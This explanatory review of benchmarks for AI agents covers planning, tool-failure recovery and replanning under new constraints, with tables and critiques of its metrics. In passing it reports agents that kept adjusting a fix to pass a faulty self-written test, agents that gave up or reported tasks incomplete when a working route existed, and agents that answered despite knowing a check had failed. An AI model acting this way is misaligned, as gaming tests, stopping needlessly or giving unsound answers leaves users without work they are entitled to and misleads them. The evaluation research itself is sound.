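Following the plan could also hurt performance. Each model fixed between 11 and 34 bugs without a plan that it failed to fix with one, although repeated runs showed that much of this difference was random variation. In these cases, the plan had led the model to write a faulty test for reproducing the bug, and the model then kept changing its fix to pass that test. Liu and colleagues recommend using plan compliance to monitor agents, but not as a target to maximise.

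In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, adherence also predicts success poorly. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek completed all the steps of its sequential plans but only 16 percent of the steps of its hierarchical ones. Yet it fixed 44 percent of bugs with hierarchical plans and 40 percent with sequential ones. Full adherence was easy with sequential plans because the agent could rewrite the remaining steps as it went. The hierarchical plans averaged nearly 14 steps, and the agent often ran out of budget before finishing them.

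### Plan scores and success on ALFWorld

The study's main evidence on plan quality comes from ALFWorld. Gemma-4-26B scored the plans of the other two models, and the table shows the average score out of 3 next to the share of tasks completed.

| How the agent used the plan | DeepSeek: plan score | DeepSeek: success | Qwen: plan score | Qwen: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As context | 2.84 | 48% | 2.76 | 54% |
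| Predefined | 2.75 | 55% | 2.44 | 56% |
| Sequential | 2.84 | 64% | 2.66 | 68% |
| Hierarchical | 2.72 | 85% | 2.82 | 74% |
| Search | 2.53 | 91% | 1.94 | 79% |

With DeepSeek, plans given as context succeeded 48 percent of the time and enforced sequential plans succeeded 64 percent of the time, although both had the same average score of 2.84. For both models, search plans had the lowest scores and the highest success rates.

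These comparisons between rows change the method of execution along with the plan, so they can't show whether a better plan helps on its own. To test that, the researchers calculated the correlation between plan score and success across the 134 tasks for each combination of row, model and random seed. The 20 correlations range from −0.06 to 0.18. Eleven are negative, and the average is 0.03.

Taken at face value, the low correlations mean that the judge's score barely predicts which tasks an agent will complete. But several things might lower the correlations even if good plans do matter.

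**Most plans scored near the maximum.** The average was 2.84 out of 3, which leaves little variation to correlate with success. If every plan scored either 2 or 3, then 84 percent scored 3. In that case, with 48 percent of tasks completed, the correlation could not exceed 0.42, even if every plan that scored 2 failed. If the plans that scored 3 succeeded 14 percentage points more often than the others, the correlation would be only 0.10, although an engineer would care about that difference.

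Chance also has a large effect in this example, because only about 21 of the 134 plans score below 3. The margin of error for a single correlation is about ±0.17, almost as large as the highest correlation in the study. Averaging all 20 correlations reduces the error, but by less than it would if each came from a different set of chores instead of the same 134.

Qwen's search plans offer a small check on the ceiling-effect explanation. They have the lowest average score, 1.94, and therefore the most room to vary. Their correlations with success, 0.16 and 0.18, are two of the three highest of the 20, as a ceiling effect would produce. But even 0.18 is weak, corresponding to about 3 percent of the variation in success.

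**One model, Gemma, scored all the plans.** This makes the scores comparable, but any systematic error in Gemma's scoring affects all of them. Gemma completed only 15 percent of the ALFWorld tasks when given a plan as context, so it may be unable to tell which plans work there. The annotators checked the order checker but not the plan scores. If Gemma scores plans as inconsistently as Agent GPA's judge did, that would also weaken the correlations.

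The rubric also suits search plans less well than some others. It marks down redundant steps, but a search plan consists of alternatives, most of which will turn out to be unnecessary. For example, one plan had separate routes for finding a tomato in the fridge and on the countertop. Search plans may have scored low partly for this reason.

**Search had more attempts.** With search, DeepSeek ran an average of 3.3 alternative plans per ALFWorld task, so its 91 percent success rate is for the run the judge picked, not for a typical plan. For comparison, the researchers ran the plain loop without a plan three times and had the same judge pick one run. Over all three seeds, DeepSeek succeeded on 53 percent of tasks this way and 92 percent with search. Qwen succeeded on 66 percent without a plan and 80 percent with search.

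Extra attempts therefore explain little of DeepSeek's advantage with search but much of Qwen's. If a task counts as complete when any of the three plain runs succeeds, Qwen completes 76 percent of tasks, almost as many as with search. Under the same lenient rule, DeepSeek completes 96 percent and Qwen 90 percent in three attempts with hierarchical plans, and both do better than with search.

The hierarchical row is better evidence than the search row that execution matters, because the hierarchical agent doesn't get several attempts to choose from. DeepSeek's hierarchical plans scored slightly lower than the plans it had as context (2.72 against 2.84), but it completed 85 percent of the tasks with the hierarchical plans and 48 percent with the others. The hierarchical program calls the model more often, so some of the gain may come from extra computation. Even so, the 37-point gain is far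 larger than one would expect from the plan scores.

Simply putting a plan in the prompt made little difference to the success rate. Across all twelve combinations of model and benchmark, the change ranged from −2.4 to +4.4 percentage points compared with no plan.

By this judge's ratings, most of the ALFWorld plans were good, and the differences among them mattered much less than how the agent carried them out. Liu and colleagues deliberately included worse plans and did see an effect of the plan, so the ALFWorld results don't show that plan quality is unimportant.

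### Human-written plans and replanning on the web

*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* compares agents' plans with reference plans based on expert annotations, instead of asking a judge for a general score. It uses 104 tasks on live websites from the Mind2Web-Live benchmark, in which experts had marked the essential stages of each task. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, turned these stages into short plans, which the researchers corrected by hand. The same model then matched the steps of each agent's plan to those in the reference plan.

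The main agent also ran on GPT-5 nano. It wrote plans both in plain language and in PDDL, a formal language in which each step has stated preconditions and effects. The PDDL plans were closer to the human ones:

| | Plain language | PDDL |
|---|---|---|
| Human steps with one exact match | 60.6% | 67.7% |
| Human steps split into several | 29.5% | 22.7% |
| Human steps missing | 4.2% | 2.2% |
| Agent's steps with no human counterpart | 29.4% | 15.4% |

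The agent rarely left out a step, but its plans were longer than the human ones. Human plans averaged about three steps, while the agent's averaged 5.5 when written in plain language and 4.4 in PDDL.

The most informative test gave each agent the human plan to carry out. GPT-5 nano completed only 36.4 percent of the tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 29.2 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 17.3 percent. A good plan was clearly not enough for these three agents, though they are small, cheap models from 2025 and stronger ones would probably do better. About a third of GPT-5 nano's actions changed nothing on the page, and about a third of its attempts to open an address directly led to pages that didn't exist.

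One task was to find the deals at Great Escape, a theme park, on the Six Flags website. The agent's PDDL plan was to open the deals section, select the park and extract the deals. This is a reasonable plan, arguably better than the human one, which stops at the ticket store. But the agent tried repeatedly to select the park from a drop-down menu and failed.

The example also shows why matching a human plan is an imperfect measure of quality, as do the results for split steps. When the agent divided a human step it had been unable to carry out, the smaller steps were achievable in 68 percent of cases for plain language and 73 percent for PDDL. Under the exact-match rate, those useful divisions count as departures from the human plan.

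Replanning made the agent's plans less like the human ones but more successful. After a failed attempt, the agent could revise its plan once, either by continuing from the last successful step or by starting again. Exact matches with the human plans fell from 60.6 to 56.1 percent in plain language and from 67.7 to 59.0 percent in PDDL, yet the agent completed more of its subgoals and more tasks. It had now seen the website, so it could plan around what was there.

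The fall in similarity may be partly an artefact. Agents continuing an old plan were instructed to list only the remaining steps. If the comparison used the full human plan, steps the agent had already finished would count as missing. Missing steps did rise from 2.2 to 14.5 percent in PDDL, but they hardly changed in plain language, so this can't explain the whole fall.

The gain in success also can't be credited to the new plan alone, because replanning gives the agent a second attempt too, and comparing runs with and without replanning doesn't separate the two effects. A second attempt with the old plan would have been a useful comparison. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek's success rate without any plan rose from 44 to 60 percent when a task counted as a success if any of three attempts succeeded.

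The measure of success is also imperfect. GPT-5 nano judged whether each run had completed its task, and the researchers agreed with 43 of the 50 judgments they checked. They agreed with 41 of 50 judgments about single subgoals.

### Using a plan score for diagnosis

A plan score can still help locate a fault. If DeepSeek's plans score 2.84 and half the runs fail, changing how the agent carries out the plans is probably a better first repair than rewriting them, and this approach worked on ALFWorld. If a low-scoring plan omits a necessary check or relies on a tool that doesn't exist, a developer can correct it before the agent acts.

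An engineer can test whether the plan is at fault by replacing it with a known good one and leaving the rest of the agent unchanged. If the success rate rises, the plan was part of the problem; if it barely changes, the fault is probably in execution. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, human plans worked better than the agent's plain-language plans but only slightly better than its PDDL plans, so the agent had little to gain from better plans once it used PDDL.

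Measuring adherence adds information if evaluators also check why the agent departed from its plan. An agent that skips a step because it forgot needs a reminder or a program that enforces the plan. But if the agent skips washing a mug because it is already clean, enforcing the plan would waste an action.

A plan score is less useful for choosing between agents. A difference between 2.75 and 2.84 is too small to matter when the method of execution can change success by 37 points. The score also doesn't show whether the agent picked the right kind of plan for the task. When DeepSeek chose its own kind of plan on ALFWorld, it completed 72 percent of the tasks, but it would have completed 92 percent by always using search. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, randomly reassigning each model's choices among the tasks made no reliable difference to its success on any benchmark.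 The models chose some kinds of plan more often than others, but there was no sign that they matched the plan to the task.

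## ToolMaze: measuring recovery when tools fail

ToolMaze tests how well an agent adapts when a tool breaks partway through a task. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues used it in June 2026 to measure how often nine language models noticed a fault and found a way around it. The user's request stays the same throughout a run, whereas another benchmark, AdaPlanBench, adds new requirements as the agent works.

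### How the tasks work

Zhu and colleagues wrote 270 simulated tools, modelled on real services for travel, finance, shopping, office work and home devices. A language model combines some of these tools into a graph. Each node is a tool call, and each arrow leads from one call to a later call that uses its result. A very short graph might have three calls that look up a share price, convert it to euros and email the answer.

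The researchers also grouped tools, and sequences of tools, that can replace each other. This lets a program list every valid route through the graph before any agent sees the task. A language model then writes the user's request. A second model reads the request and works out which tool calls are needed, and the researchers keep the task only if those calls match the graph.

An agent therefore doesn't lose marks for departing from the shortest route, although the list covers only the substitutes that the researchers defined.

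There are 100 tasks of each of four structures:

- **Linear:** there is only one route, so a permanently broken tool makes the task impossible.
- **Single substitute:** one step has a replacement, such as a second service for share prices.
- **Alternative sequence:** a whole sequence of calls has a replacement. For example, an agent might reach a colleague by finding an address and sending an email, or by finding a phone number and sending a text.
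- **Several branches:** the task has two or more such choices. These tasks take 11 calls on average and have about six valid routes each.

### The four faults

Each task runs once with working tools and once with each of four faults, which makes 2,000 runs per model. A program between the agent and the tools replaces the reply to a particular call with a fixed faulty one, so every model gets the same fault at the same point.

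| Fault | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Visible, temporary | The first call returns error 503, "Service Temporarily Unavailable" | Call again |
| Visible, permanent | Every call returns error 410, "Tool Permanently Removed" | Take another route, or stop if there is none |
| Hidden, temporary | The first call returns a price of −$50 | Call again |
| Hidden, permanent | Every request for Beijing's weather returns Tokyo's | Take another route, or stop if there is none |

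A language model wrote the hidden faults and was instructed to make errors that a reader could spot by common sense, without checking another source. Examples include a list with a stated total of ten but only two items, and a record with a last-update date earlier than its creation date.

If several tools can do the same job, the fault affects whichever one the agent calls first, and the others work normally. An agent therefore can't finish a task and appear to have adapted just because it happened to choose a working tool first.

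### Success, recovery and cost

Zhu and colleagues calculate three scores for each kind of fault. For run $i$, let $s_i = 1$ if the agent completes the task, $m_i = 1$ if it meets the fault and $r_i = 1$ if it recovers, with 0 otherwise. Let $c_i$ be the number of tool calls from the fault to the end of the run, and $c_i^*$ the smallest number that would have been enough. For $N$ runs, the success rate is the average of $s_i$, as before, and the other two scores are

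$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\sum_i m_i r_i}{\sum_i m_i}$$

$$\text{recovery cost} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i m_i\left(1 - s_i\,\frac{c_i^*}{\max(c_i,\,c_i^*)}\right)$$

A cost of 0 is best. Here are six invented runs with a permanent, visible fault in the share-price tool. The counts include the first failed call.

| Run | What the agent does | Fewest calls | Calls made | Success | Recovery | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
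| 1 | Switches to a substitute and finishes | 4 | 4 | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| 2 | Repeats the broken call four times, then switches and finishes | 4 | 8 | Yes | Yes | 0.5 |
| 3 | Switches, but never sends the email | 4 | 3 | No | Yes | 1 |
| 4 | Has no other route, so stops and reports the failure | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| 5 | Repeats the broken call until it runs out of steps | 4 | 20 | No | No | 1 |
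| 6 | Gives up before reaching the broken tool | – | – | No | – | 0 |

Three of the six runs succeed, so the success rate is 50 percent. The fault occurs in five runs and the agent recovers in four of them, so the recovery rate is 80 percent. The costs total 2.5, and dividing by the six runs gives a recovery cost of 0.42.

Run 6 doesn't count toward the recovery rate because the agent had nothing to recover from. Counting it as a failure to recover would attribute an earlier mistake to how the agent handled the fault.

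Run 4 counts as a recovery because the task had become impossible. If the only source of share prices is gone, an agent that carries on has to invent a price and email it. Stopping should not count as a recovery if another route exists, but in one published example, a model gets credit for stopping even though its home-heating task had another route.

The recovery cost is flawed because it divides by all runs, including those that never met the fault, so an agent can lower its cost and look more efficient by failing early. In the linear tasks with permanent hidden faults, Qwen3.5-397B had a lower cost than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.79 against 0.92) because more of its runs failed before meeting the fault. The published rates imply that Qwen met the fault in 80 of its 100 runs and recovered in 6, while Claude met it in 95 and recovered in 12. Dividing by only the runs that met the fault gives 0.99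 for Qwen and 0.97 for Claude.

This affects the benchmark's overall score, which combines all three measures. With the standard instructions, Claude completed more tasks than Qwen3.5-397B, both without faults and with each kind of fault, but had a lower overall score (27 against 32). The success rate is a safer basis for comparing models.

### Results by fault type

The table shows success rates for five of the nine models. Where there are two numbers, the first is with standard instructions and the second is with instructions that warn of tool failures.

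| Success rate (%) | No fault | Visible, temporary | Visible, permanent | Hidden, temporary | Hidden, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.00 | 49.00 → 75.50 | 27.00 → 39.50 | 5.75 → 27.75 | 6.00 → 25.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.25 | 59.75 → 65.25 | 30.00 → 42.50 | 6.75 → 43.25 | 9.00 → 34.00 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.75 | 68.00 → 71.25 | 34.75 → 46.75 | 12.00 → 25.50 | 9.75 → 19.75 |
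| GLM-5.1 | 75.75 | 60.00 → 66.25 | 32.50 → 37.00 | 8.00 → 14.75 | 8.50 → 17.00 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.50 | 36.50 → 44.25 | 22.75 → 25.25 | 9.50 → 9.25 | 7.25 → 9.00 |

Hidden faults, where a tool's reply is wrong but looks normal, reduced success rates by far the most. Without faults, Claude had the highest success rate of the nine models, at 77 percent, but it completed only about 6 percent of tasks with hidden faults. DeepSeek-V4-Pro handled temporary errors almost perfectly, but it also usually failed when faults were hidden.

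The warning didn't remove this gap. With the warning, the nine models recovered from 81 percent of temporary visible faults but only 28 percent of temporary hidden ones, although calling the tool again fixes both. For permanent faults, the rates were 38 percent for visible faults and 18 percent for hidden ones.

Completion rates also depended on the structure of the task. With permanent visible faults and no warning, Claude completed 55 percent of the tasks that had a single substitute tool but only 6 percent of the linear ones, where it should have stopped. The standard instructions tell the agent to complete every part of the request and don't mention stopping, so it may have failed some of the linear tasks because it followed its instructions, not because it couldn't adapt.

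A bug in ToolMaze may also have lowered the original scores of models that often write several tool calls at once. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, found that when a model wrote several calls in one reply, the program ran only the first but kept all of them in the conversation, so it appeared to the model that all had run. They fixed the bug for their own tests.

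### Does recovery improve more slowly with scale?

Zhu and colleagues conclude that fault tolerance improves 3.66 times more slowly with model size than basic task execution. For the six models in their study that anyone can download, they fitted one straight line to success without faults and another to the recovery rate, with model size on a logarithmic scale. For each tenfold increase in size, success rose by 17.85 percentage points and recovery by 4.88, a ratio of 3.66.

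The arithmetic is right, but the six models come from four developers, so the effect of size can't be separated from differences in training. The two Qwen3.5 models are a better comparison because they belong to the same generation. One has 35 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and the other has 397 billion. With standard instructions, they completed 41.5 and 42.0 percent of tasks without faults, and their average recovery rates were 29.5 and 29.6 percent. The larger model is about eleven times the size of the smaller one, but its scores were at most half a percentage point higher.

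When a weak model fails before it reaches the broken tool, its basic success score falls but its recovery score does not. On single-substitute tasks with temporary visible faults, the published rates imply that Qwen3.5-35B reached the fault in 59 of 100 runs and recovered in 41. The much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached it in 94 and recovered in 73. DeepSeek recovered in almost twice as many runs, but the recovery rates, 69 and 78 percent, look fairly similar.

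Comparing the models' task success rates gives a different result. Without faults, DeepSeek completed 1.7 times as many tasks as Qwen3.5-35B. With faults, averaged over all four kinds and without the warning, it completed 1.8 times as many. The 3.66 figure therefore depends heavily on how recovery is defined, and it is weak evidence that larger models gain less in fault tolerance than in basic ability.

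### What the warning changes

The warning helped most models handle hidden faults. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained the most, with its success rate on temporary hidden faults rising from 6.75 to 43.25 percent. Gemini could evidently detect many of the errors, but it rarely checked a tool's reply for them unless the instructions warned it to. MiniMax-M2.7's results hardly changed, so a warning isn't enough for every model.

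The new instructions warn the agent that tools may fail and tell it to check whether each reply makes sense. They also mention that different combinations of tools may work, and ask the agent to stop and report the problem if no approach works. ToolMaze doesn't test these parts separately, so it can't show that suspicion alone caused the gains.

The instruction to stop raised Gemini's success rate with permanent hidden faults by 25 percentage points overall. About half of that gain came from linear tasks, where stopping is correct and Gemini's success rate rose from 5 to 54 percent.

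GPT-5.5 may have learned to stop too readily. With permanent visible faults, the warning raised its recovery rate on linear tasks from about 19 to 86 percent, but the rate fell from 11 to 5 percent on tasks that required switching to another sequence of tools.

Distrusting tools can also do harm when the tools are working. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) points out that the best way to act with unreliable tools may differ from the best way with reliable ones. An agent that rejects good data wastes calls or abandons tasks it could have finished. *ToolFailBench*, another benchmark, therefore counts ignoring a tool's result as a failure.

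It is unclear whether ToolMaze measures how much the warning lowers scores when no tool fails. Zhu and colleagues write that they used the warning only in runs with faults, but they report separate no-fault scores for the two sets of instructions. If the second set included the warning, scores fell only slightly, from 77.00 to 76.25 percent for Claude and from 71.25 to 68.75 percent for Gemini.

### Adapting to a fault or suspecting one

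To deal with a hidden fault, an agent has to doubt the tool's reply, recognise what is wrong and then choose a suitable response. ToolMaze's scores combine all three steps, but only the last is adaptability in the sense of changing course.

Dip and colleagues showed that overcoming temporary hidden faults requires very little adapting. They ran seven downloadable models on 180 ToolMaze tasks, with a checklist for inspecting replies and automatic warnings about suspicious ones. The models completed 39.9 percent of the tasks with temporary hidden faults. The researchers then used a crude rule in which the program sent every call twice and showed the agent only the second reply. Success rose to 60.4 percent, although the agents never saw the fault and so had nothing to adapt to.

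This rule would be dangerous in practice because it also repeats bookings, payments and messages. It hardly helped with permanent hidden faults, where success rose only from 25.6 to 27.0 percent. Those faults are a better test of adaptability, at least in tasks that can be completed another way.

In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) studied what agents need in such cases. They took 80 of ToolMaze's harder tasks with hidden faults, half temporary and half permanent, and left the warning on. A program learned from other tasks what normal replies look like. When a reply broke the pattern, the program attached a note describing the problem and listing tools that could do the same step. Across four models from DeepSeek and Qwen, the completion rate rose from 10.9 to 28.1 percent.

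They then tested the parts of the note on 57 other tasks with two DeepSeek models, this time attaching a general caution to every reply. The models completed 29 of 114 runs without a note, 30 with the caution alone, and 43 when the note also listed suitable tools. On these harder tasks, the agents seem to have needed help finding an alternative more than they needed a further warning. The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit from the caution alone.

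Agents may also recognise a problem and carry on anyway. In a separate test, Dip and colleagues asked agents to count records using a service that silently ignored part of the query. Seven models gave a wrong count in 74.0 percent of runs. Telling them that the count had failed a consistency check lowered the rate only to 70.1 percent, though they reported less confidence in their answers. When the instructions also let them answer "cannot be determined", it fell to 18.2 percent.

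A low score on hidden faults doesn't show which ability is missing. The agent may have missed the fault, failed to find another route, or treated an answer as required. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) distinguishes some of these causes by scoring detection separately from replanning and recovery, and by measuring how often agents report a fault when there is none. *Bench2Robust* (2026) separates tasks where the original route still works, tasks where the agent must switch, and tasks where no route remains. An average over these cases can hide the fact that an agent always retries or always stops.

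### Newer models and later tests

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since the ToolMaze study. The two later ToolMaze experiments described above used either downloadable models or models from other developers, so they don't show how the three companies' newest models would score.

Agents show signs of progress on visible faults. In *AgentFaultBench*, Gupta (2026) had agents file incident reports in a working copy of GitLab, a site for managing software projects, while a program made some requests fail. In the later experiments, GPT-6.1 Sol and a Claude model, given no advice, completed every observed case in which recovery was possible. The instructions already contained the reports' wording, so this tested the agents on carrying out a known task.

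Advice could still lower the success rate. In Gupta's main experiment, the older GPT-4o mini succeeded in 142 of 216 runs with a neutral reminder to continue and 124 with specific advice. In all 20 runs where only the reminder worked, the service was limiting requests for a few seconds, and the agent with advice stopped calling tools and reported that it couldn't finish. The advice told it to report the task as incomplete if a step remained blocked, although other parts of the message may have contributed. In an earlier experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol also did worse with advice, by about 8 percentage points.

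Hidden faults remained difficult for the newer models that Panthi and Abdelfattah tested in August 2026. Without the added notes, MiniMax M3 completed 5 of the 80 harder ToolMaze tasks, or 6.25 percent. Its predecessor, M2.7, had averaged 5.75 percent on the same kinds of task in the original study. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 16 and 17 percent in the two studies, which suggests that the results are fairly repeatable. Letting it reason at length before acting raised the number of tasks it completed only from 13 to 14.

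People seem to handle damaged replies better than models do. In *ToolRobustBench* (2026), people recovered at least part of the answer in 68.3 percent of sampled cases, while the best model succeeded in 27.8 percent. The comparison favours people because a partial answer was enough for them, but it suggests that many of the damaged replies contained useful information that the models missed.

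## AdaPlanBench: measuring replanning as new constraints appear

*AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can keep revising a plan as it learns of new restrictions, many of them the user's own preferences. It does not break tools, as ToolMaze does. The agent solves a household problem in writing. It starts out knowing none of the restrictions and learns of each one only by proposing a plan that breaks it.

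### How the constraints work

The 307 tasks come from MacGyver, a collection of practical problems that call for inventive use of objects. Liu and colleagues removed the original limits on tools, which left short questions such as how to get the wrinkles out of a suit.

AdaPlanBench uses hidden constraints to block the obvious ways of doing each task. To create them, three language models proposed plans for each task, and another model turned the objects in those plans into constraints. A world constraint makes an object unavailable, for example because the house has no iron. A user constraint is a preference about how an object works, such as a concern about tools that generate high heat. The three models then planned again under these constraints, which exposed more methods to block. After two rounds, the average task had about 20 world constraints and 22 user constraints. The main results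 use these constraints.

Blocking every method would make a task impossible, so GPT-5.4 checked the lists and removed constraints that would rule out MacGyver's own solution.

On each turn, the agent writes one complete plan, and judge models compare it with the full list. If the plan uses any missing objects, the agent learns about all of them. It learns which user preferences it has broken only once every object in its plan is available.

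The instructions require the agent to give exactly one plan, with no conditional alternatives such as "if there is no iron", so it discovers constraints by breaking them. In a real home, it would often do better to ask which items are available.

### One task, turn by turn

Here is how the suit task might go. The two constraints are the study's own examples, and the plans are invented.

| Turn | Plan | Constraints broken | What the agent learns |
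|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Press the suit with an iron | No iron, no high heat | There is no iron |
| 2 | Hold it over a boiling kettle | No high heat | The user is wary of high heat |
| 3 | Use a hair dryer on its hottest setting | No high heat | A reminder about high heat |
| 4 | Mist it with water, smooth it by hand and let it hang | None | The run ends |

The iron breaks both constraints, but the agent is told only that the iron is missing. Choosing the kettle is therefore a new mistake. Choosing the hair dryer after that is a repeated violation, because the agent has already been told about the heat constraint.

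A run ends when a plan breaks no constraints, when the agent has used 20 turns, or when two of the agent's plans in a row break only constraints it already knows about. Under the last rule, another high-heat plan on turn 4 would have ended this run as a failure. Only GPT-5 ever reached the 20-turn limit, and it did so once.

### Accuracy, valid plan rate and repeated violations

A plan that breaks no constraints is valid but may still be bad, so three other judge models grade it from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including whether it would achieve the goal, is physically plausible and anticipates damage. To pass this rubric, the plan must average at least 4 on each quality.

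For task $i$, let $v_i = 1$ if the final plan is valid and $q_i = 1$ if it passes the rubric, with 0 otherwise. For $N$ tasks,

$$\text{valid plan rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i \qquad\qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\,q_i$$

The repeated violations metric is the average number of times per task that the agent breaks a constraint it already knows about. The published formula misses some of these violations because it counts only the constraints named in that turn's feedback, and the feedback leaves out preferences whenever an object is missing. If an agent ignores a known preference and also tries to use a missing tool, the formula doesn't count the preference violation.

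### Results for ten models

The fourth column divides accuracy by the valid plan rate, which gives the share of valid plans that also passed the rubric.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Valid plan rate (%) | Valid plans that passed (%) | Repeated violations, world | Repeated violations, user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.75 | 89.58 | 76 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 61.89 | 85.34 | 73 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
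| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.32 | 90.23 | 48 | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 42.35 | 67.75 | 63 | 0.97 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 35.53 | 76.97 | 46 | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.53 | 91.21 | 38 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29.32 | 83.71 | 35 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.92 | 80.13 | 22 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.26 | 73.62 | 23 | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.38 | 82.35 | 17 | 0.24 | 0.61 |

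GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 67.75 percent. The margin of error is about five points for most models, so GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini are too close to rank with confidence.

AdaPlanBench's study, from June, includes neither Claude Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra, which Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked first and second for general ability in November 2026. The study's scores are therefore a poor guide to what the best current agents can do.

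### Valid plans that don't work

Gemini 3.1 Pro met every constraint in 280 of the 307 tasks, more than any other model. Only 106 of those 280 plans passed the rubric.

One of its failed plans for a wrinkled shirt was to lay the shirt on the floor and leave a mattress on top of it for an hour. This avoids heat and moisture, presumably because earlier feedback had ruled them out, but a mattress is too soft to press out creases. To clear a blocked toilet, Gemini suggested pouring in ice cubes and flushing so that the ice would push the blockage through the pipe, but ice floats. GPT-5 made similar mistakes. Asked to repair a lamp with damaged wiring, it instead proposed tying a bag over the plug, writing a warning on it and putting the lamp away in a box.

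An agent can thus keep changing its plan to meet each new constraint until the plan no longer achieves the goal. The valid plan rate alone would rank Gemini 3.1 Pro first, but it comes sixth on accuracy. Scoring only the first plan would be no better, because an excellent plan to iron a suit doesn't show what the agent would do without an iron. A score for adaptability has to include the quality of the revised plan, or it rewards agents that meet the constraints by giving up on the goal.

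Some of Gemini's 174 rejected plans may still have worked, because a plan that would remove the wrinkles but might scratch the floor can also fail the rubric. Gemini's lowest average grade was for anticipating damage and other side effects, at 3.68 compared with GPT-5's 4.76. Its average for effectiveness was 4.06, compared with 4.57. The published scores don't separate plans that failed over side effects from plans that wouldn't work, so the 57-point gap between validity and accuracy overstates how often a plan stopped working.

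The gap also depends on the pass mark. If plans needed only a 3 on every quality, Gemini's accuracy would be 69 percent and GPT-5's 85 percent. But a pass mark of 4 is more sensible, because the rubric gives a 3 for effectiveness to plans whose limitations keep them from fully completing the task.

### Forgetting, or running out of good plans?

To test whether agents fail because they lose track of what the user has told them, Liu and colleagues added a list of all known constraints to every turn. Valid plan rates typically rose by 5 to 15 percentage points, but accuracy rose by less than 3 points for three of the four models. The agents did forget constraints, but reminding them was rarely enough to produce a working plan.

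In another experiment, the agent also learned which parts of the rubric its valid plan had failed and could revise the plan up to six times. Accuracy improved by about 10 points, but the valid plan rate fell by about 20 points for the two proprietary models and 40 for the two open ones.

The study's explanation is that agents attend to the latest complaint and neglect earlier ones. That may be right, but with about 40 constraints per task, a new method is also likely to break some that the agent hasn't been told about. Those violations would lower the valid plan rate even if the agent remembered everything it had been told. Counting repeated and new violations separately in this experiment would help distinguish the two explanations.

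Plans also scored worse in later turns. This is only weak evidence that long exchanges make an agent plan worse, because easy tasks tend to end early and the harder ones remain. The comparison across constraint levels is more reliable because it uses the same tasks. Both accuracy and the valid plan rate fell as the number of constraints grew.

Agents performed worse under user constraints than under world constraints when the researchers tested each kind alone. A missing iron rules out one tool, while a user's dislike of high heat rules out the iron, the kettle, the hair dryer and the tumble dryer.

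None of these tests fully separates adapting from planning under many restrictions. Giving the agent all 40 constraints at the start would provide a baseline. If it did just as badly, the difficulty of the task would explain the failures, not the need to replan.

### The limits of written plans and judged constraints

Nobody carries out the plans, so a judge has to estimate whether they would work. This is easy enough for a mattress or a shirt, but harder when success depends on how tight a lid is or how bad a blockage is. Liu and colleagues chose text to keep errors of vision and movement out of the score, but this means the agent never gets the most useful feedback, which is seeing the result of a step, such as a shirt that is still wrinkled.

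Eight annotators with PhD-level training graded the final plans of 240 runs. On six of the eight qualities, their grades matched the judges' average exactly in at least 60 percent of cases. The exceptions were physical plausibility and effectiveness, on which the study bases its main explanation of why plans fail. Across all the qualities, more than 80 percent of grades were within one point of the judges' average, but because the pass mark is 4, a one-point difference can decide the result.

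The constraint judge was more dependable. It found exactly the same violations as a majority of human annotators in about 90 percent of 166 turns. If its mistakes were independent across turns, about 42 percent of five-turn runs would still contain at least one. A false alarm makes the agent abandon a good plan, and a missed violation ends the run too soon. Some cases have no clear answer, such as whether hanging the suit in a bathroom while a hot shower runs counts as using high heat.

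The constraints are also stranger than those of real users. In one task, the agent has to open a jar of pickles for someone who refuses to run water over the lid, pry it, strike it, use a wrench or wear kitchen gloves. A real person would probably give up one of these preferences, but the simulated user never does.

### Δτ-Bench: when the tools change between runs

AdaPlanBench only removes options. Software can also gain them, and an agent that keeps its old routine may then succeed but waste effort. *Δτ-Bench* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, October 2026) measures how well agents handle both kinds of change. It has 1,588 tasks, 397 of them for testing, in 42 fields such as artist booking and livestock health. Its collection of 800 to 900 tools goes through six successive versions. Between versions, some tools are renamed, split, merged or removed, and some descriptions become incomplete or outdated,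 but every task remains possible.

For each task and version, a program finds the route with the fewest tool calls among those the benchmark knows of. Let $w_i$ be the length of this route, $\hat{w}_i$ the number of calls the agent makes, and $s_i = 1$ if the agent succeeds and 0 if it doesn't. The agent's efficiency on the task is

$$e_i = s_i \cdot \min\left(\frac{w_i}{\hat{w}_i},\, 1\right)$$

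The *improvement discovery rate* is the average of $e_i$ over tasks whose shortest route has become shorter since the previous version. The *degradation adaptation rate* is the average over tasks whose shortest route has become longer. Qiao and colleagues also calculate both rates using an estimated cost per call instead of the number of calls.

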